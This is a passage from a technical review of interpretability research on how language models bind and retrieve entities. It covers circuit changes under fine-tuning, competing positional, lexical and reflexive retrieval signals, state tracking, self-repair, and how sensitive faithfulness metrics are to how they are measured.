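The score also exceeds the full model's 0.66, perhaps because some of Llama-7B's other heads reduce its accuracy, although Prakash and colleagues did not identify any. If such heads exist, fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing their interference. Consistent with this, Llama-7B trails Goat by 16 points when all heads are active, but by only 4 when both run the Goat circuit. The FLoat circuit supports this idea less, since it scores 0.69 in Llama-7B and 0.82 in FLoat, a gap of 13 points. Researchers could test the idea directly by disabling the suspected heads in both Llama-7B and Goat and checking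 whether Llama-7B improves more.

Prakash and colleagues describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original. Each keeps 54 of the original 72 heads in the same groups, but its Value Fetcher group lacks 13 of the original 40. In Goat, five of those 13 appear among the Position Transmitters instead. Four of the five are still Value Fetchers in FLoat, which was trained on the same data. Either those four heads changed roles in one model but not the other, or the groups are less distinct than their names suggest.

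The masking method also identified roles for a smaller share of the heads in the larger circuits. It assigned an object or position role to 59 of the 72 heads in Llama-7B (82%), but to only 89 of 175 in Goat (51%) and 95 of 175 in FLoat (54%). The remaining heads could be redundant copies that the method left out because it penalises patching more heads than necessary, or they could do something that the three tests don't measure. The claim that the added heads perform the same functions is therefore well supported for only about half of the heads in each larger circuit.

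Fine-tuning changed the list of heads in the circuit, but there is fairly good evidence that the model still uses the label to find a position and the position to find the object. Results from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* favor calling this the same mechanism, defined by those steps rather than by the heads. The two CodeLlama-13B circuits, for initial and added objects, differ in many of their heads, but the directions that carry position in one work equally well for the other.

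Even the second definition may not cover everything FLoat does. When Prakash and colleagues removed all 68 Value Fetchers from FLoat, the full model still scored 0.51, while its circuit scored 0.08. The corresponding scores for Goat were 0.41 and 0.21. FLoat's 0.51 is too high to be mostly guesswork, as Llama-7B's 0.19 without its Value Fetchers could have been, so heads outside the circuit must often find the right object, at least when the Value Fetchers are missing. As with Llama-7B, readers can't detect this gap from the circuit's faithfulness of 1.00 in its own model.

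Fine-tuning may have created this second route to the object or strengthened one that Llama-7B already had. Removing the same 68 heads from Llama-7B would help distinguish these possibilities, but Prakash and colleagues removed only the 40 heads in Llama-7B's own circuit.

Removing seven Position Transmitters from Llama-7B left its accuracy at 0.23, which suggested that position information had another route to the final token. Removing 28 from Goat left its accuracy at 0.13, about the level of chance. Some of the additional transmitters in Goat's larger circuit may be that other route.

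### When fine-tuning builds something new

Studies of other tasks suggest that fine-tuning reuses a model's relevant abilities when it has them, and changes the model more when it doesn't. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, a model learned to count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, with little or no practice on "b". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" using strings that often contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer on those strings by counting "a" and adding one.

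With a low learning rate, which changes the weights only slightly at each step, the model tended to use this shortcut. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count "a". Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a "wrapper" around the old ability. When pretraining had included more practice with "b", the model learned to count "b" without the shortcut, even though it had not done this well before fine-tuning. With a higher learning rate and little practice with "b" during pretraining, the count of "a" became harder to read from the model's vectors, so fine-tuning had done more than add a wrapper.

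*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also concludes that later training adjusts a mechanism formed in pretraining. It cites evidence that models reuse existing components when fine-tuning makes them rely more on the prompt.

The clearest disagreement with Prakash and colleagues comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They chose mathematical tasks that the models did poorly before fine-tuning and traced circuits at successive stages of training, mainly in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. On three tasks, the connections between components changed at two to three times the rate of the components themselves. They argue that earlier studies found little restructuring because the models could already do the tasks, or because the fine-tuning data were too general.

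The two sets of results may not conflict as much as this suggests. Prakash and colleagues compared lists of heads, which would stay the same if fine-tuning rewired the heads without replacing them. Connections also have more room to change, since a circuit can include most of a model's components while using only 5% of its connections. Wang, Hu and colleagues found circuits with a faithfulness of at least 77% even before fine-tuning, when the model was bad at the tasks. A faithful circuit can therefore describe how a model fails, so high faithfulness before and after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model already had the ability.

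The training method also affects how much a circuit changes. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits before and after training for mathematical reasoning. When a model learned from a stronger model's outputs, about two-thirds of the heads in the original circuits remained active, but many new heads joined them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, added far fewer. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise found that, at peak performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than supervised fine-tuning did.

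A head that becomes active after training isn't necessarily responsible for the improvement. Park and colleagues disabled 5 to 10 new heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its score on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling new heads raised the 2025 score from 43.3% to 46.6% and the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. They also traced each model's circuit using the opening words typical of that model's answers, so some heads may have looked new only because they were processing different text.

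## Entity retrieval from longer lists: three mechanisms instead of one

The Llama-7B box circuit finds "apple" using a signal for its position in the list. Feng and Steinhardt found that LLaMA-30B's answers hardly changed when they moved the vectors for names and countries to other token positions. These results seem to conflict, but they are compatible if "position" in the circuit means order among entity groups, which are sets of entities that a text mentions together in one clause, such as the apple and Box F. As the model processes the text, it encodes in its vectors whether a group came first, second or third. Feng and Steinhardt moved the vectors after the model had computed them, so the encoded order moved too.

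### Order versus token position

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for this record of order. They gave Llama-2-7B 1,000 descriptions of seven boxes, each followed by a question about one box, and saved the vector at the box label in the question. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly around layer 8, the vectors lined up along one direction in the order the boxes appeared in the text, regardless of their labels. Dai and colleagues call this the ordering ID. They found the same pattern in Llama-3-8B, FLoat-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

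In an ordinary list, later boxes also have higher token positions, so the direction could encode token position instead of the order of the boxes. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues put filler of different lengths, such as "I will find out that", in front of the list. The filler shifts every token in the list but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. A vector's place along the direction correlated strongly with the box's order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. The vectors also lined up by order when the researchers added copies of a fixed clause so that boxes at different places in the order had the same token position.

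The model uses this information when it answers. In one text, the coffee is in Box Z, followed by the stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat in other boxes. Dai and colleagues shifted the vector at "Z" in the question along the order direction, one step at a time. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of "coat", and four gave "string". The researchers say the answer can repeat or skip an object because each place in the list covers a range of values, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. Across many texts, the object that gained most was roughly the one whose place matched the number of steps.

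The order direction contains little information about whether an object and a box belong together. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that nothing was in any box ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"), the order values of objects and boxes remained strongly correlated. A model that relied on this direction alone would pair the first object with the first box whether or not the text said so. The researchers took their vectors only from the question and did not identify the circuit that creates or uses the order information.

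### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can use order to retrieve a word. In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the payload, which is the information the model may use later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the token where the model uses the payload. An attention head there turns the pointer into a query that matches the key made from the address, then copies the payload forward.

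In the box example, "first" is the address at "apple", and the word "apple" is the payload. The Position Transmitters bring a pointer meaning "first" to the final token, and the Value Fetchers use it to find and copy "apple". This suits a model that processes text from left to right, since it can label "apple" before the question specifies a box.

The researchers studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. In the test stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to name what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character could not have seen it being filled. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model answers correctly.

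The clearest evidence for a pointer comes from patching the final token in Llama-3-70B. Suppose the answer to a question about one story is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the final token's vector from the second story into the first, one layer at a time. After layer 56, the model gave the second story's answer, "tea", in all 80 cases, so the vector already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. The vector at this depth must mean something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was given.

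An earlier lookback produces that pointer. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the characters and containers contain their order, and in layers 33 to 38, the vectors at the drinks contain copies of it. When the question names Bob and the bottle, the model uses their order to retrieve the order of the right drink, and then retrieves the drink itself. To show that the order starts at the characters and containers, the researchers swapped the vectors there while holding those at the drinks fixed, because an ordinary swap would change the pointer and the address together, and they would still match.

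The model seems to use another lookback when a story says "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The sentence about who can see whom affects the answer through its own vectors in layers 10 to 23, and through the question's vectors after layer 31. Between those ranges, patching either set of vectors alone has no effect, but patching both changes the answer, as expected if one set holds an address and the other a pointer. The researchers have only initial evidence about what the payload is.

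Prakash, Shapira and colleagues trace more of the retrieval than the earlier binding studies do, but each of their stories has only two characters and two drinks. A pointer only has to distinguish first from second, so the experiments can't show whether order remains reliable in longer lists.

### One patch, three predictions

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested nine instruction-tuned models on lists of up to 20 entity groups. The models came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks, and the other models on only two, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival.

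They compare three ways to retrieve an entity:

- The positional mechanism uses the place of the group in the list.
- The lexical mechanism uses the entity named in the question. For "What does Tim love?", it looks for the food in Tim's group.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers designed pairs of texts to tell them apart. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The second text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. They copy the vector at the final token from the second text into the original, just before the model would retrieve the answer.

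| What determines the answer | What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional mechanism | The second group | jam |
| Lexical mechanism | Ann's group | ale |
| Reflexive mechanism | The token "pie" | pie |
| No effect of the patch | – | tea |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions that give the later entity and ask for the earlier one. To answer "What does Tim love?", it can search for a token labelled "Tim" and find "tea", because the vector at "tea" can include a copy of "Tim". A similar search fails for "Who loves tea?", because attention only looks back and the vector at "Tim" can't include anything about "tea". The model instead has to store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" while it reads the text. When "tea" appears in the question, the model retrieves that pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it back to "Tim".

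The patch above can't distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the word "pie" itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original. If the copied vector already contained the answer, the model should output "cod". It did not, as expected from a pointer to a token that doesn't exist in the original text. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model did output "cod", so it does not generally suppress words absent from the text.

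The researchers also used attention knockout on Gemma-2-2B to trace where the signals come from. When the answer came first in its group, as "Tim" does when the question is "Who loves tea?", blocking the entity in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after the entity named in the question, accuracy was still 90% with attention to every entity in the list blocked in all layers. The lexical mechanism needs only the word in the question at this stage, whereas the reflexive mechanism first needs a pointer retrieved from the text.

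This distinction may matter for the Llama-7B circuit. The prompts used to study it ask for an object that comes before its label, so the lexical mechanism isn't available. If Llama-7B uses a reflexive pointer there, the original tests could easily have missed it. The alternate texts in the position test contained different objects, and a pointer to one of those would have no target in the original text. That might be one reason patching the Position Transmitters had a limited effect, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test Llama-7B.

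### Where order becomes unreliable

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled Gemma-2-2B's answers when the copied vector pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When the vector pointed to the middle, this mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers. The lexical mechanism accounted for much of the rest when the answer was the last entity in its group, and the reflexive mechanism did so when the answer was the first. Both contributed when the answer was in between.

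Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group that the positional mechanism pointed to. For example, a vector pointing to the tenth group might lead the model to answer from the ninth or twelfth. The positional signal therefore spreads over several neighbouring groups in the middle of the list, while the lexical and reflexive signals each point to a single group.

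A separate test with classifiers gave the same result. The classifiers could easily use the model's vectors to distinguish the first and last groups, but the vectors for middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that a model can't reliably distinguish binding IDs that are close together.

A longer list also contains more tokens, which could be the real cause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore added filler to lists of 3 to 19 groups until each had as many tokens as a list of 20 groups. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

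The signals also affect one another. When the lexical signal points to a group near the positional one, the lexical signal strengthens and the positional one weakens. A nearby reflexive signal suppresses the lexical one. If the researchers remove the entities that the lexical and reflexive signals refer to, the model relies on the positional signal instead and often picks a group next to the right one.

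The 20% figure is how often the model follows the positional signal when the researchers make the signals point to different entities. It doesn't mean that the model gets 80% of mid-list questions wrong, or that order contributes a fifth of the computation in a normal prompt. When they made the positional signal point to the same entity as either the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently chose that entity.

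Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B show the same general pattern as Gemma-2-2B: the positional mechanism dominates at the ends of the list, and the other mechanisms matter more in the middle. For Llama 3.1 8B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues plot the results of the patches but do not fit the numerical model described below. Within the Qwen family, the positional mechanism is more effective in larger models. The general pattern also holds when the wording varies from one group to the next, using 12 phrasings such as "the ball ended up in box Q".

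### Predicting the answer from three signals

To test whether the three mechanisms are enough to explain the patched model's behaviour, the researchers wrote a formula that predicts its output. It gives each group i in the list a score

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

where p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p, so that it can be wider in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If p is 6, l is 10 and r is 14, then group 6 and its neighbours share the positional score, while groups 10 and 14 each get an extra amount. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

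For a list of 20, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and three that set the width of the curve. For each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, the researchers made 150 patches and averaged the model's output. They fitted the formula on 70% of these averages and used another 15% for the final test.

The score is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The table gives results for the music task, where each group has a musician, a genre and an instrument.

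| Version of the formula | Gemma-2-2B, answer first in group | Gemma-2-2B, answer last | Qwen2.5-7B, answer first | Qwen2.5-7B, answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| All three, positional signal limited to one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
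| Positional signal only, spread over neighbours | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Positional signal only, limited to one group | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The full formula's score averages 0.95 for Gemma-2-2B, the basis for the paper's claim of 95% agreement. The ablated versions support the argument about word order, because removing the reflexive signal sharply lowers the score when the answer comes first in its group, and removing the lexical signal lowers it when the answer comes last.

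The headline scores make the earlier view look weaker than it is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues represent that view by a positional signal that puts all the probability on one group. This signal scores no better than treating every group equally, but much of the problem is that it is assumed to be perfectly precise. In Qwen2.5-7B, a positional signal that can spread to neighbouring groups scores 0.86 by itself when the answer comes first. Order is still the most important signal in that case, and the reflexive mechanism improves the prediction by less than it does in Gemma-2-2B.

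The formula predicts an average over 150 patches, which hides differences between prompts, so 95% agreement doesn't mean that it predicts 95 out of 100 individual answers. Since equal probabilities already score about 0.5, only the upper half of the scale is useful.

In a test closer to ordinary text, the researchers put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups in the box task. Gemma-2-2B's behaviour changed little when the text became ten times longer. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional mechanism partly replaced it, although the positional mechanism also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

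Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts. The explanation is plausible for lists like these, but the filler deliberately contains nothing the model would need to track, while a real document mentions many other people and objects that it would.

### Which components produce the signals

Given p, l and r, the formula predicts what the model does. It doesn't show which heads write these signals, which weights compare them with the entities in the text, or why the model tracks order less precisely in the middle of the list. The knockouts narrow down the layers and token positions involved, but a band of layers in Gemma-2-2B still contains many heads and MLP layers.

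Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, fill in part of this gap for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. They ask which features make a head attend to a particular token. For a feature such as order, they collect pairs of queries and keys that match on that feature and other pairs that don't, keeping everything else the same. They then compute

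ΔC = mean of q kᵀ (matching) − mean of q kᵀ (not matching)

where q is a query and k is a key. The strongest directions in this matrix are the ones that the head uses to compare the feature.

To validate the method, Lee and colleagues trained small attention heads on a task with two known features. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each feature when the head had enough dimensions for both, but not when the head had to represent them in overlapping directions. In the two language models, they located directions for order and for the lexical signal, which lets them divide an attention score into a part due to each feature and an unexplained remainder. They point out that researchers have to choose the features in advance, and these may not be the units that the model uses. The method also starts from queries and keys that have already been computed, so it doesn't show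 how the order information got into them.

It is also unclear how much binding information one token can hold. *Mixing Mechanisms* and the lookback study both assume that a token can carry labels for several entities. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models store information about the current entity and the previous one at the same token, in largely separate directions. But the models it examined in detail, which were not frontier models, struggled with a task that seems to require using several bindings from one token. They mostly compensate by attending to the tokens where each entity was current.

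### When the contents change

Everything so far concerns lists that stay the same. If someone moves an object, a model could update its record of every box as it reads, or compute only what the question requires, once it has been asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* supports the second possibility. The researchers trained classifiers on the vector at CodeLlama-13B's final token, "the", after texts that describe objects being added, removed and moved. One classifier predicted whether an object was in the box the question asked about, and reached nearly 90% accuracy on objects that the text mentioned (chance is about 50%). Another predicted which box each object was in, and stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%).

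The model seems to gather the changes to the relevant box in parallel, rather than applying them one after another across its layers once it has identified the box. If it applied them in sequence, classifiers should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but they did not. Gathering the changes in parallel helps explain why the model can get their order wrong.

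A model can also have the right information about removals and not use it. CodeLlama-13B marks removed objects without regard to the box, so it makes mistakes when a text puts a pill in each of two boxes and then removes one. It wrongly leaves out the remaining pill 56% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B does so 27% of the time. Yet classifiers could detect whether a particular object had left a particular box, and they did so more accurately from the vector at the box label than from the vector at the object. The model doesn't seem to use this more specific information, which faded as the number of operations grew, while the cruder mark at the object stayed fairly stable.

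Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about swaps. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then says to swap the items of Box S and Box R, and asks what Box R contains. Oh and Demberg propose that the model keeps the original pairs and changes the lookup when the question arrives, rather than attaching "sock" to Box R right after the swap. Box R normally leads to the first object, but the swap redirects the model to the second, "sock".

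They tested two Gemma models (9 and 12 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Patching showed that "sock" reaches the answer directly from its original mention, without passing through an updated vector for Box R. Patching the final token before the answer also had a stronger effect than patching the full stop after the swap instruction, where a complete update should already be present.

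In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Oh and Demberg found a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads. When they compared only the objects in the list, the circuit chose the right one 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. They then copied the attention pattern of one group of heads from a prompt that required the first object, which raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79. When the other prompt had different objects but required the same place in the list, copying the pattern raised the logit of the new object by only 0.26. These heads therefore determine which position the model attends to, and other heads retrieve the object at that position.

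The same redirection takes different forms in the two families. Oh and Demberg found the binding information in both the queries and the keys of the relevant heads in the Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in the Llama models. A circuit found in Gemma is therefore not a reliable guide to the details of the corresponding circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

Transformers can learn to combine changes step by step when their training requires it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained and fine-tuned models to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. Some learned to combine the rearrangements in groups, then combine the results. Others first used a simple rule to exclude some of the possible final arrangements. The researchers who studied CodeLlama-13B suspect that it doesn't develop such a method for boxes because the text names every object and change. A model can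 answer many of these questions by finding the right words and adjusting the lookup, without representing the final contents of all the boxes.

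## Why none of these accounts is complete from input to output

The studies of swaps and removals explain only part of a computation, as do the earlier accounts of recall and binding. The table compares the main accounts against the GPT-2 small circuit. "Left whole" means the researchers let the model carry out a step without describing what it computes.

| Study | Models | Task | Unit | Steps explained | Steps left whole | Completeness measured |
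|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Choosing the right name | Head | Route from the repeated name to the answer | MLP layers | Yes, with gaps of up to 87% of the model's score |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-J, GPT-2 XL | Recall | Layer, vector | Where subject information builds up and when it moves | How MLP layers enrich the subject; what the relation contributes | No |
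| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J, GPT-2 XL | Recall | Layer | Where an edit can introduce a new fact | How the model stored the old fact | No |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Mainly GPT-J | Recall | Vector | Subject vector to answer, for about half the relations | The components that carry out the mapping | No |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Mainly Pythia-2.8b | Recall | Head, MLP layer | What each component adds to the answer's logit | How each component arrives at its output | No |
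| Hochman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | Recall | Layer | Which layers have to process the name | What those layers compute | No |
| Feng and Steinhardt | Mainly LLaMA-30B | Binding | Vector | The form in which the model stores a pairing | How the model writes and matches the IDs | No |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-7B and fine-tuned versions | Binding | Head | Route from the box label to the object | All MLP layers; the Structure Readers | Yes, with gaps of up to 0.21 in Llama-7B |
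| *Mixing Mechanisms* | Nine models, 2 to 72 billion parameters | Binding | Vector | Which signals determine the answer | The components that produce the signals | No |

Only the two studies that propose a circuit measured its completeness. Measuring completeness requires a list of components that should be enough to do the task, and accounts based on vectors, such as binding IDs, don't include one. None of the studies uses neurons as its main unit of analysis, and they most often leave the computation inside the MLP layers unexplained.

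Some of these gaps exist because the researchers asked a limited question, and more work could close them. Others come from the models themselves or from the available methods, and more work of the same kind probably wouldn't help.

### Limited questions and narrow prompts

Prakash and colleagues did not decompose the MLP layers because they were studying how information moves between tokens. Miller and colleagues point out that Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who studied athletes and sports in Pythia-2.8b, wanted to find where in the model recall happens, so they never claimed to have the full circuit. These gaps leave the accounts incomplete, but they are not failures of the method.

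The choice of prompts can also hide a mechanism. According to *Mixing Mechanisms*, Feng and Steinhardt's study and the later lookback study used only questions about the last entity in each group, in texts with two or three groups. In such short texts the model can rely on the order of the groups, and it has little use for a reflexive pointer when the question is about the last entity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the pointer when they asked about the first entity in each group, in lists of 20 groups. This is direct evidence that narrow prompts made the earlier accounts look more complete than they were.

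Most of the recall studies also kept only correct answers, a selection that would hardly have revealed the heads that Zhang and colleagues added to the GPT-2 small circuit. None of the studies compared here repeats their test for recall in GPT-J or Llama 3.1 8B. Even among correct answers, findings about one relation may not hold for another. Hochman and colleagues found that models use different sets of layers to recall different relations. In some cases, recalling a broad category such as a place's continent took fewer layers than recalling a specific fact such as a company's headquarters. But the ranking of relations by path length differed between the two models, so the pattern may not be general.

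Broader samples would fix much of this but would take considerable labour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits. These were in small models that the OpenAI team had trained to be easy to interpret, and one has only nine connections. The Llama-7B box circuit has 72 heads, and a full account of it would also have to cover 32 MLP layers with 11,008 neurons each.

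### Neurons with many roles

Labour alone may not be enough for the MLP layers of ordinary models. One suspected cause is superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into its neurons than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. Gao and colleagues describe this as a dense network approximating a much larger, untangled sparse one. (A dense model is an ordinary one, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero.)

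One test of how superposition affects circuits compared a dense model with one whose weights were mostly zero. The two models predicted text about equally well, but the smallest circuits that did a set of simple tasks were roughly 16 times larger in the dense model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found a similar contrast for single weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models, including a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Both comparisons support superposition as a cause, but they used models far smaller than GPT-J or Llama-7B, so they don't measure how serious the problem is at that size.

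Another difficulty is that some of what a layer writes may only make sense as a response to another layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. If layers only add information about a subject, the similarity should be around zero or positive.

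Across about 100,000 tokens of text, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. Layers further apart mostly had unrelated or similar outputs. For comparison, independent random vectors with as many dimensions as those of Llama 3.1 8B would typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. The researchers found this pattern in the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

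The corrections are frequent. At a newline token, an average of 12.41 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity below −0.1, the researchers' cutoff for a correction. At the token "sustainability", the average was 7.63. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match, so the negative similarity arises at least partly because the next layer responds to the one before it. Attention and MLP layers both take part in the corrections.

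Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. If they are right, layer 11 could remove a word that ranks high in a subject's vector after layer 10. That would complicate the view that subject enrichment steadily accumulates attributes. But the similarity scores don't show what the removed content means, so we can't tell how often it consists of wrong attributes. The problem may also be smaller for Geva and colleagues' results than for later ones, because the GPT-2 family lacks the pattern and GPT-J is not in any of the seven families.

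### Components that take over when others fail

Most of the tests in these studies remove a component and measure what the model loses. Self-repair makes the loss smaller than the component's normal contribution. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair during factual recall in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model about the size of Llama-7B.

The researchers used 1,209 CounterFact prompts to compare two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how far that logit falls after they replace the layer's output with outputs from other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may also need the missing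 information.

In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's logit than it normally does. Some late MLP layers, which usually lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that normally adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would therefore seem to add only about 0.3.

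Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads in GPT-2 small might result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

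Part of the effect doesn't involve any component taking over. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a normalisation factor that grows with the vector's size. Removing a helpful head usually makes the vector smaller, so everything that remains counts for more. The change in the correct answer's logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the removal, logit is the original value, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a tiny difference in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. On average, across many layers, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

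MLP neurons account for some of the remaining repair. When the researchers removed one head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the top ten compensating for a given head on more than 16% of the tokens tested. A fixed list of backup neurons would therefore miss most of the repair.

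Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers can find circuits despite self-repair, because they only need to know which components are important. A few components matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually incomplete, so the most important ones stand out. The argument is reasonable for the main heads of a circuit. It is weaker for borderline heads, which may end up on the wrong side of the cutoff, and for completeness tests, where self-repair can be mistaken for a missing head.

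The distinction between regular and backup components may not be clear. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2 small's backup name movers also move names in ordinary text when no component is disabled. They recommend replacing a head's output with realistic values and holding the normalisation factor fixed, which removes some artefacts of the test. Neither measure settles whether the circuit should include a component that can do a job another component usually does.

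### Scores that depend on the test

Miller and colleagues recalculated the faithfulness of the GPT-2 small circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported as 87%. They varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they replaced activations with averages or with activations from other prompts, and whether they distinguished between token positions. Some combinations gave a faithfulness above 100%, which means that the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave a faithfulness below 0%, which means that the circuit scored the wrong name higher. The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median faithfulness well above 100%.

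Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

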